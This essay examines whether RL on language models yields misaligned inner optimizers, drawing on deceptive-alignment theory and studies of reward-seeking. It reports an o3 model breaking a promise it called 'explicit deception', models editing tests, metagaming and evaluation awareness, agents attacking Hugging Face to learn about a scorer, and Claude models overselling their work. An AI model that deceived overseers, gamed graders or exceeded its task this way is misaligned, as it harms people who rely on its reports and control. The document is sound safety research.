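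### Why a predictor may remain a predictor

Hubinger has also argued against the version about pure predictors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes that we can understand large pretrained models as predictors of the world. Such a model infers from a prompt what circumstances would have led to that text, then predicts what would come next. It is also myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never gives a worse answer now to make later text easier to predict. A myopic predictor would not seize computers to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would.

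They call this the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, where inner alignment means getting a model's own objective to match the base objective. The main reason is that prediction is a simple goal. The danger they have in mind is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal performs well in training only because poor performance would lead training to change it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two ways this could come about:

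- A model picks up rough substitutes for the training goal early on. It then learns what the training rewards before further training has corrected the substitutes.
- Training favors the simplest model that performs well. A model with a short, simple long-term goal, which works out what training rewards when it needs to, may be simpler than one that stores a complicated goal in its weights.

Both arguments depend on the intended goal being hard to learn. Satisfying human preferences takes a long description, even for a model that knows a great deal about the world. Predicting the next token takes very little description, because nearly all of the difficulty lies in knowing about the world, and a deceptive model would need that knowledge too. Replacing the goal of prediction with another would therefore bring little benefit in training.

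One complication, which the paper discusses at length, is that a predictor must also store some idea of which data it is predicting, including what to do in situations unlike any in its training text. A deceptive model could omit this and work out at run time which answer would serve its goal. The paper suggests keeping the data collection process simple so that its description takes up less of the network.

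Pretraining also does little to reward a model for caring about the future or for knowing about its own situation, both of which a deceptive model needs. The loss on each token doesn't depend on what happens later, and information about the model's situation rarely helps it predict text that people wrote. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Jacob Pfau objects that such information becomes more useful as developers clean their data more strictly, since a model that could work out how they chose the text would predict it better. Hubinger agrees that such information is relevant in pretraining, but thinks it matters much more in RL, where the model acts directly in the world.

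Events since 2023 have mostly supported the case against inner optimizers emerging from pretraining. Hubinger says pretraining has continued to produce predictors rather than agents despite substantial increases in scale, though he thinks this could change.

But the case against includes a warning about what happens after pretraining. A model that predicts people has to predict their long-term plans, so it probably contains the machinery for long-term planning, even if it uses this only to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that RL could change how the model uses that machinery. If a developer rewards a model for being helpful, the model may at first predict what a very helpful character would do. Training may then discard most of the character and keep only its planning, which would choose the model's actions directly.

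### What makes an inner search more likely

The 2019 paper explains when we should expect training to produce a model that searches instead of one that follows fixed rules. Simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a model gains nothing from searching. In Go or chess, almost every position is new, so a program does much better if it works out a move for each position.

A toy formula in the paper makes this precise. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Let *P* be the number of bits that training can supply and *N* the number of situations that each need their own strategy. Let *x* be the bits of search that the model does when it faces a situation, and *f*(*x*) the bits that training has to spend to produce a model that can search that well. Each situation then gets

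(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

because training has to divide its remaining effort among all the situations, while the model can spend its whole search on the one it faces. Suppose training supplies 10,000 bits, and each bit of run-time search costs 100 bits to build. The results with no search and with 50 bits of search are:

| | No search | 50 bits of search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 situations | 1,000 bits each | 550 bits each |
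| 1,000 situations | 10 bits each | 55 bits each |

With these costs, search wins once there are more than 100 situations. The paper acknowledges that the formula makes many questionable simplifications.

Hubinger and colleagues list other conditions that favor an inner search. Training tends toward compact solutions, and a method for solving any maze takes less space than a list of turns for each one. A larger network can represent more complicated algorithms, and one that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a search. Training must also be able to build the search through small changes that each improve performance. Penalizing computing time or restricting a model to a narrow range of tasks makes an inner search less likely.

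"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) predicted that most models would learn fixed rules, because developers spent far more compute on training a model than on running it. That was still a fair description of language models before o1. The text they had to predict was about as diverse as training data can be, but the fixed amount of computation per token limited how far they could search. A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens on one problem and refer back to the intermediate results in them. RL on reasoning has therefore relaxed the main limit on search.

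### The same premises when results earn the reward

When training rewards results, the argument for inner optimizers no longer has to assume that a model must predict planners. Repairing a large program requires planning whether or not anyone has written about it. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player without seeing a human game, although its designers wrote the search procedure themselves. Predicting people still matters for a language model, because its first successful rollouts come from what it learned about human reasoning.

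Rewarding results strengthens the premise that training produces a model that searches. R1-Zero learned to revisit its earlier steps without any demonstrations during the run, and the chess models considered more alternatives after RL, although they looked no further ahead. Cursor's penalty on long rollouts partly counteracts this. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that pressure to save time can also make a model more likely to pursue the wrong goal, because pursuing a convenient substitute is quicker than working out how each action serves the real objective.

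Rewarding results most changes the premise that the network's search comes to serve a goal of the network's own. A pure predictor takes its goals from the context, so it continues a weak student's homework with a weak student's answer. When a verifier scores the answer, only a correct one earns the reward, whoever seems to be writing. Over millions of rollouts, RL strengthens whatever makes the model aim at a correct result and weakens its habit of matching the writer. Training then selects goals by their results, and the context has less influence on them.

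This is still far from a goal that the model keeps in every situation. Prompts in RL nearly always state what the model should do, and the reward depends on doing it. This training could produce a model that pursues whatever goal its prompt contains and has no particular goal when the prompt contains none. The argument about inner optimizers applies only if the model keeps pursuing a goal when the prompt asks for something else.

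The next claim is that the goal differs from the base objective. For a predictor, this was unlikely because prediction is so simple. A reward is easier to mistake for something else. The 2019 paper describes an agent that earns a reward when a lamp turns on. Pressing a button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, so an agent that aims to press buttons and one that aims to light lamps behave identically. Similarly, a coding model that aims to write working programs and one that aims to pass tests earn the same rewards as long as the tests are good.

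A verifier's goal is also simple for a single problem, such as "the answer is 77". But a developer may train one model on mathematics answers, test suites, short code and tidy formatting. A description that covers each of these separately would be long, while "whatever the grader accepts" covers them all in four words. By the same reasoning used to defend predictors, the simplest goal that fits the whole of a broad RL program may be the reward itself.

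The last step of the argument is that the goal survives further training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid that runs five times. Training rewards the agent for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the agent after each of the first two runs, but not later. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

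The agent does this only if it meets three conditions:

- Its goal extends past the next change to its weights.
- It has some model of what the training selects for.
- It expects the threat of correction to end.

RL makes information about the training process more useful to a model, and a model that has read about AI already has reason to expect that training will end and deployment will follow. But the algorithms described earlier don't reward a goal that extends past the next update. In GRPO, each rollout gets its own advantage, so a rollout that gave up reward to help a later one would become less likely. The 2019 paper described goals of this kind as most plausible where actions had permanent consequences across training runs or an agent had to plan from one run to the next. Among the four premises, the survival of the goal therefore gains the least support from RL on separate problems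 with a single answer each.

### Three threats and how likely Hubinger thinks they are

Hubinger now works at Anthropic, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adapts a document that he wrote for colleagues there. It returns to three reasons for expecting difficulty with inner alignment, which he had presented at the beginning of 2024. For each, he had estimated the chance that it would turn out to be a catastrophic problem:

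| Threat | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at sufficient scale produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| RL on a pretrained model accidentally selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | no new figure |
| Enough RL on long tasks that affect the world produces a misaligned agent | 20–25% | no new figure |

These estimates are Hubinger's own judgments. He shows no calculation behind them, gives no dates by which the problems would appear, and does not say how much the three threats overlap. He bases the new estimate for pretraining on the record described above. He still calls the third threat the most concerning, but he did not say in 2025 whether 20–25% was still his figure. The midpoints for the two threats that involve RL add up to 35%, compared with 7.5% for pretraining in 2024 and 3% after the revision. That sum is too high if both could happen to the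 same model, but pretraining was never the larger part of his concern.

The threat from personas doesn't require RL to build an agent. A persona is a character that a model has learned from text, and RL may make an unpleasant one more likely because it happens to earn rewards. Hubinger says researchers could easily see that something was wrong in the cases so far, because the models often put their bad intentions in their chains of thought. He expects such problems to become harder to see as models improve. A weak model can imitate an AI from science fiction fairly well, but it would imitate a superintelligent one poorly. A stronger model could do this much better, so RL would start to favor characters based on the model's own guess at how a superintelligent AI would behave. Such a character might be benevolent or hostile, and a hostile one could be good at hiding its hostility.

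The argument about long tasks goes step by step:

1. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on long tasks that affect the world, such as running a company. These tasks reward acquiring resources and power.
2. Succeeding at them takes an agent with consistent long-term goals, so enough of this training will probably produce one, instead of drawing out a character that the base model already had.
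3. Most agents with long-term goals would behave well in training in order to keep their goals until deployment.
4. Once an agent does so, rewards put no more pressure on its goals, which can then be anything.

This argument needs only a reward that planning helps to earn, over a period long enough to make resources worth having. It doesn't depend on predicting people. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote that developers had not yet done the training that the first two steps describe. He thought they were moving toward it, and he pointed to Vending-Bench, which tests whether a model can run a business profitably over a long period. A developer could also train a model on similar tasks.

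### Would the model pursue the reward?

A common objection to such arguments comes from Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that it is wrong to assume RL produces a model that aims to get rewards. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

His main argument is that each update strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded action. Suppose someone rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot was probably processing information about trash and cans at the time, so the update strengthens routines for finding and moving trash. It wasn't computing anything about the button, so the update doesn't strengthen any routines for getting the button pressed. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it will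 still choose its actions with routines that are about trash. On this account, reward shapes the network, but the network need not have the goal of obtaining reward.

Turner also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and so produces agents that seek it. Like Scott Alexander, he points out that people don't generally aim at what evolution selected them for. Training that selects for reward selects equally for everything that reliably comes with it, such as reaching red things in the maze with red doors.

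Turner's argument applies to a family of algorithms that includes GRPO, but he said in 2022 that he had not analyzed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. This starting point matters because a language model has read about tests, graders and RL before its first rollout. Its chain of thought may well include the idea that the tests cover only a few cases, and if the rollout succeeds, the update makes that idea more likely too. A robot that has never heard of rewards has no reward-seeking thoughts for an update to strengthen. Turner has since accepted this and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary RL to produce it by itself.

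But the argument about inner optimizers would still hold even if Turner were entirely right, because he also predicts that the model's goal will differ from the base objective. He expects an agent to end up pursuing something that went along with reward in the past, such as putting trash away. He even expects the agent to protect that goal. An agent that aims at clean floors would avoid pressing the button, because pressing it would change the agent into one without that aim. The agent on the grid goes to corner A for the same reason. Turner and Hubinger disagree mostly about how harmful the resulting goals are likely to be, and Turner thinks developers should concentrate on which computations their rewards strengthen.

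*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* takes a less hopeful view of the same possibility. If training on long, varied tasks produces a model that aims at something other than reward, it must still do as well as a model that plans toward reward, or training would have replaced it. The paper argues there is no reason to expect a strange goal with the same performance to be any safer.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) takes a position between the two. It starts from the principle that we should expect AIs to have motivations that lead to behavior that causes those same motivations to be selected. A motive to get reward can fit this description, as can a motive to finish the task, or a motive to gain influence later if the model behaves well for now. All three lead to the same rollouts in training, so rewards can't distinguish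 between them. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out an important influence, the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives.

For any proposed goal, we can ask how often it would lose reward in training, which is a more specific question than whether reward is the target. A goal of hoarding computing power would make a mathematics model use a few extra tokens per rollout and might gain it no reward, so RL would slowly remove the goal. In a simulated business, the same goal could gain more reward than it loses. RL thus favors dangerous goals mainly in tasks where they increase reward, so the outcome depends heavily on which tasks developers choose.

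### Does RL only choose among characters?

Another objection is that RL doesn't create goals at all. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story. The model's goals would then be the Assistant's goals, which would come from human writing about helpful people and about AI.

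If this is all that happens, the danger is choosing the wrong character, and developers can reduce it by adding good examples of AI behavior to the training text. The objection is similar in spirit to the sharpening hypothesis.

Hubinger agrees that this describes relatively small amounts of RL, and in November 2025 he thought that current models were still largely in that range. The disagreement is over how much RL it takes to move a model out of that range. The compute figures for Grok 4 and Composer 2.5 can't settle this, because they don't measure how far a model has moved from its starting point. A better measure might be how improbable the finished model's typical rollouts are under the base model.

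By that measure, developers have been removing the restraints. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends mixing further pretraining into RL, or penalizing the model for drifting from the pretrained one, so that it keeps its general ability to predict. But Lambert reports that developers often drop this penalty when training on mathematics, and the penalty DeepSeek used for R1-Zero only slowed the drift. Cursor does its extra pretraining before RL, so it can't stop the model from drifting during RL.

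The small experiments showed that a long RL run can produce methods absent from the training data, such as the shortcuts in the invented grammar. This weakens the view that RL can only select. However, a shortcut is not a goal, and no experiment described so far shows RL giving a model a goal that none of its pretrained characters had.

A character can also be an optimizer in the relevant sense. If RL strengthens a persona that plans competently toward long-term ends, the persona's origin in fiction is little reassurance. But a model made of characters can switch between them when the prompt changes, as Hubinger says of the threat from personas, while a model with one goal of its own would pursue it under any prompt. Developers who test a model under a wide range of prompts are therefore more likely to notice a bad character than a hidden goal.

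### The length of the tasks

Most RL tasks are short. A mathematics problem ends with an answer, and a coding task ends when the tests run. The environment then resets, and whatever the model acquired during the rollout disappears. A task like this gives a model no reason to gather money or influence.

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* accepts that models trained on very short tasks probably just use rules that depend on the context, but regards this as safe only because such models are not very powerful. It argues that planning toward the reward becomes more useful as tasks get longer and more varied, and that nobody knows how to build a superhuman agent without training on such tasks.

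Rollouts have grown longer, which gives models practice at keeping to one aim over a long stretch of reasoning. But Hubinger's threat requires tasks whose outcome depends on events in the world over a long period, and token counts are a poor measure of this. A million-token proof, for example, offers few ways to gain power over anything. Kourabi and Patel's copies of websites are an intermediate case, since a model can change the state of a copied shop, but only until the task ends.

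One commenter on *o1 is a bad idea* (Demski, 2024) argues that if feedback came only after a year or more, RL would need far too much time and compute, so developers who give denser feedback will win. This bears on instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favor the same means, such as gaining resources. Dense feedback limits what a model can usefully do to reach its goal, so its instrumental goals would be local ones, tied to the training task, unless the task itself rewarded seeking power.

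Demski replies that feedback can be sparse without taking a year to arrive. Chess gives a single result at the end of a game, and programs trained on it learn to take control of the board. The commenter points out that chess programs have long been superhuman without causing this kind of trouble, since their struggle for control stays inside the game. Demski agrees that it stays there, but says that language models interact with the real world in many more ways, so similar skill in them could be a concern.

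The commenter is partly right, because long rollouts yield so little information that developers have a strong reason to add partial credit or hints. But in a simulated business, the obvious intermediate reward is the current bank balance, which would reward the model for acquiring resources at every step instead of only at the end. Denser feedback restricts the goal to what the developer measures, which helps only if that measure is harmless.

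### Where the search takes place

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) discusses a search hidden in the network's computation. Reasoning models often search in their written reasoning, where they try one approach, find a mistake and go back. The chess models from the small experiments also wrote out a tree of possible continuations. If the search takes place in this text, people can read it.

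*Conditioning Predictive Models* had already raised the hope that a model might do powerful work through many written steps while no single pass through the network was capable of a dangerous search. People or other models could then check the steps. The paper added that each step is a prediction of what some reasoner would write, so we can trust the chain only if we know what kind of reasoner the model is predicting.

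Demski thinks that o1's training damages this hope. He argues that when someone asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, the text was in a weak sense how it reached its answer, because nobody had trained it to prompt itself in clever ways. It read its own reasoning as ordinary language, as it would a person's. Outcome rewards reinforce any pattern that leads to better answers, which could be better reasoning or wording that helps the network for reasons no reader can see. In principle, the model could develop a private language. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is a mild example of drift from normal writing, although it doesn't show that the mixture carried hidden meaning.

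Some commenters on *o1 is a bad idea* see more promise in these models. One ranks four kinds of system from safest to least safe:

1. pretrained models with light post-training and a lot of surrounding software;
2. models with long chains of thought and measures that keep the text honest;
3. similar models without those measures;
4. models whose reasoning never passes through text at all.

The same commenter expects capability to increase in the opposite order, which would tempt companies to move down the list. Another commenter points out that a reasoning model still relies heavily on its pretraining when deciding what to try next, so abandoning ordinary language may not be easy.

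Rewards can also preserve text that doesn't help the model reach its answer, because GRPO reinforces every token in a successful rollout. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) compares this text to vestigial organs. In its main experiment, a model approved or rejected loan applications and was rewarded for following a secret rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. After RL, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. When it had to answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that didn't mention reasoning.

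If chance is 50%, the model kept between about half and two-thirds of its advantage over chance without writing anything. The post attributes the rest of the drop to the unfamiliar format, but the loss of written reasoning may explain some of it. The rule is also so simple that applying it takes no search, only a check of the applicant's nationality. The experiment therefore shows that a model can make a decision without its written reasoning, but not that it can plan without it.

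A variation in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* shows how a criterion can disappear from the text without anyone trying to hide it. Suppose the secret rule is to approve applicants whose net income is negative. A model that mentions income will usually conclude that a low one is bad and answer wrongly. Rollouts that don't mention income do better, so RL makes the model mention it less even as the model learns to use it. In the experiments, RL tended to make the model mention a factor more if discussing it had initially led to correct answers, and less if it had led to wrong ones.

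A commenter doubts that much useless text would survive if developers penalized length, tested the model on familiar inputs and rewarded only results. The post's author agrees that a length penalty would probably remove such text, but warns that the penalty would also reward packing more reasoning into fewer tokens, perhaps in a form people can't read. Cursor already penalizes long rollouts.

Whether a search written out in text counts as mesa-optimization depends on what we count as the system, because the 2019 definition requires the search to be internal. If the system is the network alone, the search happens partly outside it, with each pass through the network adding one token to the text. If the system is the network together with the text it is writing, the search is internal, and the growing text is the memory that Hubinger and colleagues said would make such a search easier. The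 second reading seems more useful because the network and text together solve the problem and, when the model has tools, act on the world.

The definition also requires an explicit objective, and written reasoning often contains one. A model that writes "I need a number whose digits add up to 12" has stated what it is looking for. But this objective came from the prompt and will change with the next one. The 2019 argument concerns a criterion that stays in the model from one task to the next. In a reasoning model, that criterion would be whatever determines which of several attempts to keep. A coding model that writes two programs and submits one might choose the one that does what the user asked, or the one most likely to pass the tests. It may state its reason in the text, or the choice may happen inside the network without any trace in the text.

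If the search happens in the text, developers can find the objective by reading the text. If it happens in the network, they need other methods, such as examining the network's internal activity. Running the loan test on a task that needs planning, such as the larger Countdown puzzles, would help to tell which is true. If a model's accuracy fell close to zero when it had to answer immediately, most of the search must have been in the text. If accuracy remained high, the network would be searching without writing the search down, which is the case the 2019 paper was about.

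## What have models trained on outcomes turned out to pursue?

A coding model that aims to write working programs can earn the same reward as one that aims only to pass tests, so researchers can tell the two apart only in situations where they behave differently. Since 2025, several groups have built such situations for models from the largest developers, including versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its RL training.

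### Four things that earn the same reward

A model trained on outcomes may have learned to do the task its developers intended, or to get a high score by any means. It may have picked up habits that earned reward in training, such as listing its achievements in a confident tone, and repeat them without pursuing a goal. Or, as the persona view suggests, RL may have made one of the characters from pretraining more likely, so that the model acts as that character would.

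These possibilities would lead to different behavior when the user disagrees with the grader. A grader is any automatic process that scores or checks a model's output, including the verifier in RL.

| What the model learned | The grader and the user want different things | A trick stops earning reward | The prompt is unlike anything in RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended task | Sides with the user | Never relied on the trick | Behaves normally |
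| A high score | Sides with the grader | Drops the trick | Looks for signs of what a grader would reward |
| Habits | Does what it did before | Keeps using the trick | Behaves normally unless something triggers the habit |
| A persona | Does what the character would do | Keeps the trick if it suits the character | Shows the character's other traits |

One model can fit several rows. It might try to please users in ordinary conversation and graders on coding tasks like those in its RL training, so a result on coding may not hold for conversation.

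### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. To change a model's beliefs, they fine-tuned it on thousands of invented news articles, internal memos and similar documents, using the ordinary next-token loss. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, while users prefer single ones. A second copy of the model learned from a set with these preferences reversed. Python accepts either kind, so the model has no technical reason to choose. The measure is

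gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers single quotes

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and near zero for one that writes from habit.

The documents have to describe a disagreement because, if they give only one party's preference, the model guesses what the others want. In an early trial, the researchers taught a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership wanted to comply and adopted the style. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because a capable model may treat the statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did this in one example and submitted code in the style that users preferred.

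To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each copy was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the copy trained to please users still slightly favored the grader, as the original model had. Changes in the gap between versions of one model are therefore more informative than any single gap.

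The researchers compared four copies of o3 saved during its capabilities RL, the training meant to make it more able, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, the leadership and EU law as the run went on. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The gaps changed little when the documents set those other parties against each other, so RL had not just made the model more responsive to documents in general.

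They then replaced coding style with a choice about honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. Some documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and others said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
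|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late copy had broken its promise about 87% of the time. The documents made it keep its word nine times out of ten by changing its idea of what the grader would reward. In one rollout with the opposite documents, the model recalled that the leadership treated every broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, then broke it, and described this in its chain of thought as "explicit deception".

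Habit alone can't explain this result, because a habit of breaking promises wouldn't disappear when the model's belief about the grader changed. A persona could still explain it, because human writing includes many students who write whatever the examiner wants to hear. The result also comes from a single RL run and mostly short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief.

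Learning to cheat made models more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with RL on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On a choice between two ways of building a list in Python, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the RL had taught the models something broader than that trick. The effect on Kimi may be smaller partly because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and Kimi is another company's model.

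### Reasoning about the grader

The o3 experiment changed beliefs that the model might never have acted on by itself. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines how often the model thought about graders without that prompting. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters don't have.

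One form of metagaming is evaluation awareness, in which the model writes that it is probably in a test of its good behavior. During o3's capabilities RL, the rate of evaluation awareness on such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no training on them. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability. Metagaming in the broader sense, such as wondering about hidden tests or what earns a reward, increased on both kinds of test.

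Longer chains of thought don't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose on a task where the reasoning hardly changed in length. The model also searched more often for a grader in its environment. It came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, which OpenAI's researchers found only by reading many transcripts.

In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would stop its release. References to the evaluation became much more common over the RL run. When the researchers said instead that scoring below the threshold would stop its release, there was no such increase. If these references were only a verbal habit, they should have increased in both versions.

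Metagaming appeared alongside both good and bad behavior. In many of the tests of good behavior, the rate of misaligned actions rose during training or stayed similarly high. In one of these tests, where the model could give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers, the rate fluctuated without a significant net change. When asked directly to tell real transcripts from tests, the version from late in training did not do significantly better than the early one. RL seems to have changed how often the model thought about being tested more than its ability to recognize a test.

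Safety training gave mixed results. In a test where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of capabilities RL and the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In the test where a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

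### When cheating spreads to other behavior

OpenAI also tested the late o3 copy with two sets of questions from an Anthropic study in which a model had become much more broadly misaligned, and found no misaligned behavior or reasoning. But o3 had very rarely succeeded at reward hacking in that part of its training, and the Anthropic study covered what happens when a model does succeed.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Early cases came from fine-tuning on code with security holes. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that a model that learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other situations, even without deliberately bad examples. Højmark and colleagues interpret such results to mean that models come to treat the grader's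 approval as separate from doing the task.

A later experiment supports the link to cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose clearly at about the time a model learned to reward hack, and that runs where the model never learned to showed no such rise. Reward hacking can also have a narrower effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4o and o3-mini to reward hack. Both models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but became substantially more deceptive on most of three other tests. In GPT-4o, the training also strengthened an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona, though less than training on bad advice or insecure code did.

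The persona view, if right, would explain this spread. In human writing, people who cheat and hide it often have other faults too, so an update that makes cheating more likely may also make a dishonest character more likely, even on questions unrelated to coding. If the model had learned only to edit test files, we wouldn't expect it to become more deceptive elsewhere.

Inoculation prompting tests this explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added an instruction to each training prompt that explicitly asked for the unwanted behavior, such as writing code that works only on the test cases. One data set contained mathematics problems in which the user's guess was always correct, so a model could learn either to solve the problem or to agree with the user. When tested without the instruction, the models in four fine-tuning experiments had learned much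 less of the bad behavior and almost as much of the useful skill. Changing the prompts in irrelevant ways had much less effect.

Wichers and colleagues think the instruction to cheat removes the pressure to learn cheating. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time when asked for working code and 90% of the time when asked to cheat. Counting only the decision to cheat, a cheating example produces a loss of 6.6 bits under the ordinary prompt and 0.15 bits under the instruction. With the instruction, the model already does what the example shows, so training barely changes its behavior. In most cases, prompts that made the model misbehave more before training also better protected it from learning to misbehave.

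That explains why the model doesn't learn to cheat in general, but not why inoculation also prevents wider misbehavior when the model does learn to cheat in training. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, by one of the technique's inventors, reports that Anthropic's study found this effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models whose training prompts presented cheating as acceptable had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never learned to cheat. A model that cheats because someone asked it to is being obedient, so there is less reason for it to take on a dishonest character. These results show that the same rewarded output can teach a model different lessons, depending on the prompt.

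The exact mechanism is still unclear. *Shallow Beliefs* also fine-tuned a model on invented documents until it believed that reward hacking was compatible with good behavior. The model kept that belief under hostile questioning and approved of its own cheating, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment. In the o3 experiment, by contrast, the invented documents did change the model's behavior. Perhaps a model uses a belief about the grader when choosing an action, while the character that RL strengthens depends more on the wording of the prompt.

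Inoculation also requires a developer to know in advance which behavior to ask for. In some experiments by Wichers and colleagues, models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Højmark and colleagues call the technique a partial remedy and cite work in which common interventions hid misalignment until something in the prompt brought it out.

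### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

Agents in a real incident also acted on what they believed about a grader. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought. Most agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the evaluation.

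METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was learning about the scorer in about 60 of them and finding solutions or earlier attempts in about 30. METR's staff didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

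The agents wanted this information because they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. They already had answers that METR thinks would have passed, and as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check. So the agents gave up a score they could probably have had, to satisfy a check that apparently didn't exist. This behavior fits a model that pursues the grader's approval better than one that repeats habits or one that wants to do the task its developers intended. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them.

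Other behavior doesn't fit the pursuit of a personal score. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest, and METR saw no sign of free-riding. Some wrote that their own score was probably lost anyway. Others wrote about fairness and helping their peers, which sounds more like a character from human writing than an agent pursuing the reward that GRPO calculates for each rollout.

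The agents' lack of interest in changing their chains of thought may be a result of RL. They worried that the scorer would examine their actions but seemed to assume it would ignore their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned this in training, since OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize chains of thought, though they could also have got the idea from the paper that introduced the evaluation. The incident is good evidence about what the agents were after, but METR couldn't run its own experiments on the main model and did not investigate how training produced the behavior, so it is weak evidence about which stage of training was responsible.

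### Learned habits and poor incentives

A few months before the incident, Ryan Greenblatt, who later took part in METR's investigation, described a milder kind of misalignment. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reports that models he used for research oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long tasks with little supervision and results that were hard to check.

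Greenblatt thinks the models tend to make their work look successful, which he calls apparent-success-seeking. He attributes much of this to a "kludge" of motivations that did well in training, rather than one consistent aim. He doesn't think the models have coherent misaligned goals or are deliberately sabotaging the work. He thinks the main cause is that developers grade hard-to-check tasks badly. A model that skips the difficult part without saying so may get a better grade than one that tries it and visibly fails.

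His examples fit this account. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment, it often left out large parts and didn't say so in its report. But if he then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately admitted it hadn't. A model set on deceiving him would probably have kept hiding the omissions. Opus 4.5 also tended to stop just before it ran out of space for text. It may have picked up this habit in training where running out meant failure.

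Greenblatt relies on his own experience and says his unusual way of using the models probably makes these problems more common. He gave about a 70% chance that they would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but expected similar problems to persist where even experts can't easily check the work. He sees risk even in the milder reading, because a model trained to look successful over longer and longer periods could eventually try to take control of whatever judges its success.

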